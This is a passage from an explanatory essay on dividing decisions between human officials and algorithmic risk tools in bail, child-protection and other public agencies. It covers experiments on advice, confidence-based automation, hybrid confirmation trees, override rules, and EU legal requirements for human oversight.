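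Maximizing the model's accuracy over all 300 may therefore be the wrong goal. If people are more willing to take advice in cases they would get wrong, the model should be trained on their mistakes as well as on outcomes. In an online experiment, participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with advice from one of several algorithms. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. Participants who used it did better than unaided participants and any of the algorithms alone.

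The researchers knew how good every applicant was, but a court would struggle to train a model on judges' mistakes because of selective labels. Officials might also respond differently once they notice that the tool advises only in some cases. They might trust its advice more, or assume that a case without a recommendation needs no special care.

### Support that adapts to the person

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos adapt the help to the person as well as the case. Their system, described in AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, chooses between a full recommendation, a partial explanation and no answer, based on the person's current skill, how much they enjoy analytical thinking and the model's confidence. It uses reinforcement learning, which tries different actions and favours those that have worked best. The designer can set it to aim for accuracy now or for what the person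 learns over time.

Participants in two online experiments (316 and 964 people) chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. Those whose support was optimised for accuracy made more accurate choices than those who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In many cases, person and system together did better than either alone. But such a system needs data on which decisions were right to learn what help works, so selective labels and long delays would be as much of a problem for it as for a judge. Defendants might also object if the help their judge received depended on a personality questionnaire.

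### Letting the model decide the confident cases

The designs described so far leave every decision to a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) lets the model decide some cases alone. The figures here come from the paper's August 2026 version.

The method needs one statistic, *V*(*x*), which is the share of cases that people classify correctly when shown a model probability of *x*. The probabilities must be calibrated, so that 70 per cent of the cases given a probability of 70 per cent turn out positive. Anyone who follows the model is then right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The model should decide alone where *V*(*x*) is lower than that probability, and a person should decide where it is higher.

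How much the person should see also depends on the shape of *V*. Suppose half of the remaining cases have a probability of 40 per cent and half have 60 per cent. If people see these figures, their accuracy is the average of *V*(0.4) and *V*(0.6). If they learn only that the average probability is 50 per cent, their accuracy is *V*(0.5). When *V* curves upwards, showing the exact figures gives accuracy at least as high as showing the average, so the designer should show them. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the designer selected the cases.

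To estimate *V*, the researchers asked 1,501 online participants in the United States to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each participant judged 30 statements, saw the language model GPT-4o's probability that each was true, and could look things up. When the model put the probability at 50 per cent, participants were right 62 per cent of the time. When it was below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they did worse than they would have by following the model, mainly because of the overconfidence described earlier. They also took about 40 per cent less time when the model was certain than when it put the probability at 50 per cent.

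The researchers then used *V* to choose designs for a second experiment with new participants:

| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People | The model's probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| The model | – | 73.3% |
| The model if confident, otherwise people | Only the average probability for their cases | 74.7% |
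| The model if confident, otherwise people | The model's probability | 74.9% |

Predictions based on the first experiment were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy for all five designs that involved people, which is good evidence that the method works for this task. Dividing the cases produced almost all of the gain over the model alone. Showing people the probability in their share of the cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Dividing the cases also cut people's average time per statement from 45 seconds to 20.

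The gain from involving people may not last. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division of statements between people and the model would still send a substantial share to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone.

Applying the method to bail would require some changes. The table treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so a court with a detention threshold of 20 per cent would need to measure how well judges do near 20 per cent, not near 50. It would also need to know what the people it jailed would have done if released. Because *V*(*x*) is an average, it may favour automation if judges make many needless overrides among low-risk defendants, even if they also catch a few broken-leg exceptions. Nobody would then look for those exceptions. Allegheny's defaults, which a supervisor can override, are a milder version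 of the same idea.

### A second person to break ties

In a hybrid confirmation tree, one person and the model judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person also judges the case independently, and the majority answer is used. Nobody sees the model's answer or has to work out when to trust it.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with ordinary advice, where a person sees the model's answer and then decides. It used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on subjects including skin cancer, fake videos and whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95 per cent interval 3.73 to 5.27).

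The tree helps because people rarely change their minds. When the model disagreed with a person and was right, people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time, while a second person who hadn't seen its answer agreed with it 71 per cent of the time. The tree did worse when the model was wrong, because the second person rejected the model's answer only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people receiving advice. But the model was right in 77 per cent of all cases, and in every 1,000 cases it was right in about 210 disagreements and wrong in about 130. Compared with giving people advice, the tree therefore gained about 78 correct decisions and lost about 43.

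A procedure can be more accurate than ordinary advice and still less accurate than the model alone. If the errors of the model and the two people are independent, and the people are equally accurate, the paper's formula implies that the tree beats the model only when the square of a person's odds of being right exceeds the model's odds. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4, so people need odds above 2, or an accuracy above 67 per cent. In the earlier example, people were right 70 per cent of the time, so the tree would get about 826 of the 1,000 cases right, against 800 for the model, and would need a second person in 380 cases. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time and the model 87 per cent, so an agency interested only in accuracy should have used the model.

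Across the ten datasets, between 22 and 49 per cent of cases needed a second judgement, which would mean roughly 18 to 39 extra judgements a day at Allegheny's 80 daily decisions. An agency could limit the extra work by keeping its best people for ties. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, when a top performer broke the tie, the least accurate third of people gained about 17 points more from the tree than from advice.

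Berger and colleagues calculated these results by pairing judgements that people had already made, so nobody has yet shown that the procedure works as well in an office. A real tiebreaker would know that the case was disputed. In the comparison, the tree also used two people's judgements, while ordinary advice used only one. The score in the Colorado trial may have helped by directing people's attention to what the records leave out, and the model's answer can't do that if it stays hidden.

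### Discretion that depends on skill

Another option is to let only some officials override the model. The case for doing so runs like this:

1. Some officials improve on the model when they override it, others make its decisions worse, and these differences last.
2. The agency can measure the differences well enough to tell the two groups apart.
3. Officials who qualify will still do well when the model or their caseload changes.
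4. The bad overrides this prevents outweigh the good ones it loses.
5. The agency may legitimately give officials in the same job different powers.

If all five premises hold, the agency should reserve discretion for officials with a good record. The bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang supports the first, because judges' results differed widely and a judge's earlier results predicted later ones.

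The second premise is much weaker. Suppose the true gaps between 62 judges and the model follow a bell curve, with the judges averaging 2.4 points more misconduct and 10 per cent of them doing better than the model. With 500 released defendants per judge, chance adds an error to each measured gap, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. About ten judges would then appear to beat the model, but only about four of them really would, and two others who were better would be missed. If the ten were given discretion, they would as a group have slightly more misconduct than the model. A judge would need to appear about 1.8 points better than the model before the best estimate gave her any advantage, and only about three of the 62 would qualify.

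The third and fourth premises need evidence that few agencies have. A judge's advantage may disappear when the model is updated, and an official with a poor overall record may be the only person who knows that a family's file contains a mistake. The agency would need an exception for officials who know such facts, perhaps letting them ask a colleague to override the model.

The fifth premise raises a question of equal treatment. Suppose two defendants have the same record, and each has a sister who will drive him to court. One judge is allowed to act on this and the other is not, so only one defendant goes home. Defenders of the rule can reply that outcomes already depend on which judge is on duty, but the rule would make a difference between judges official policy. Sending cases with possible extenuating information to a judge who has discretion would be fairer than assigning them by rota.

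Judicial independence is a stronger objection. Judges are supposed to apply the law without fear that an unpopular decision will lose them their powers. Whoever measured their skill would also decide what counts as a good decision, and judges might respond by becoming stricter, as some did before an election. Child-protection workers have no comparable constitutional protection, and their employers already give supervisors powers that screeners lack, so the proposal is easier to defend at a hotline than in a court. Even at a hotline, it would be easier to measure which kinds of override tend to work across the agency than which individuals are good at them.

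### Written reasons, caps and second review

An agency can let everyone keep their discretion but make overriding harder by requiring a written reason, limiting the number of overrides or asking a second person to approve each one. All three depend on someone being able to tell good overrides from bad ones.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, an official's 100 overrides based on private information added 30 correct decisions, but 200 others cost 29. The table shows how each rule might change that:

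| Rule | If it separates the two kinds of override | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason | Deters half of the 200 and none of the 100: gain of about 16 | Deters half of each: gain of about 1 |
| Cap of 100 | Official keeps the 100 based on private information: gain of 30 | Official keeps a random 100: almost no gain |
| Second review | Reviewer approves 80% of the 100 and 40% of the 200: gain of about 12 | Reviewer approves 80% of each: gain of about 1 |

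A cap on overrides has the largest potential gain and costs almost nothing to run, but it is the most dangerous option. When Allegheny's software showed wrong scores, screeners needed to override them unusually often, and a cap would have stopped them just when their judgement was most useful. An agency that wants a cap should respond to reaching it by checking the model, not by blocking further overrides.

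Written reasons take little effort to collect and provide the data for a feedback report, but they probably do little to improve a decision if officials can just enter a stock phrase. A better form would have officials state what they know that the model doesn't take into account, and how they know it.

Second review costs the most, but it is the only one of the three that adds a second person's judgement. The reviewer should form a view of the case before learning what the official or the model decided. Reviews should also cover overrides in both directions. Otherwise officials may stop attempting the kind that reviewers tend to reject, as may have happened at ICE.

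### What European law requires

European Union law sometimes requires agencies to leave a person with the power to override a model. Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some tools for assessing whether a person will reoffend or qualifies for public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. Article 26 requires agencies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

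For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. This is stricter than the hybrid confirmation tree, which involves a second person only after a disagreement.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

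Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

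An agency might not satisfy Article 22 just by adding a person who approves whatever the model recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. So the division of cases that Agarwal and colleagues found best for fact-checking could be unlawful for decisions about benefits unless a specific law allowed it.

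### Accuracy and accountability

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that they assume abilities people don't have. Telling officials to watch for over-reliance does not enable them to recognise a bad recommendation. Green's larger worry is that such rules make faulty tools look safe. The agency can point to the human in charge, and when something goes wrong, a front-line worker takes the blame instead of the people who bought the tool. He proposes that agencies should have to show, before using a tool, that it suits the decision and that their form of oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review that evidence.

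Much of the evidence from bail, radiology and benefits work supports Green's claim about ability. But he may ask too much of oversight if he judges it only by whether it makes decisions more accurate. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable. A defendant who tells a judge that his record has been mixed up with his brother's needs someone who will listen, has the power to change the decision and must explain a refusal. That would matter even if judges' overrides didn't lower the average misconduct rate.

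This reply justifies a hearing or an appeal, but not relying on the same judge to catch the model's errors. Accountability also fails if the reviewer has only a few minutes per case and expects trouble for disagreeing. An agency could accept both arguments by testing the tool and the oversight together before launch, as Green proposes, and by giving everyone affected the right to challenge the result before a person with the time and authority to change it. Officials would still make mistakes, but the agency could no longer cite human review as proof that the model was safe.
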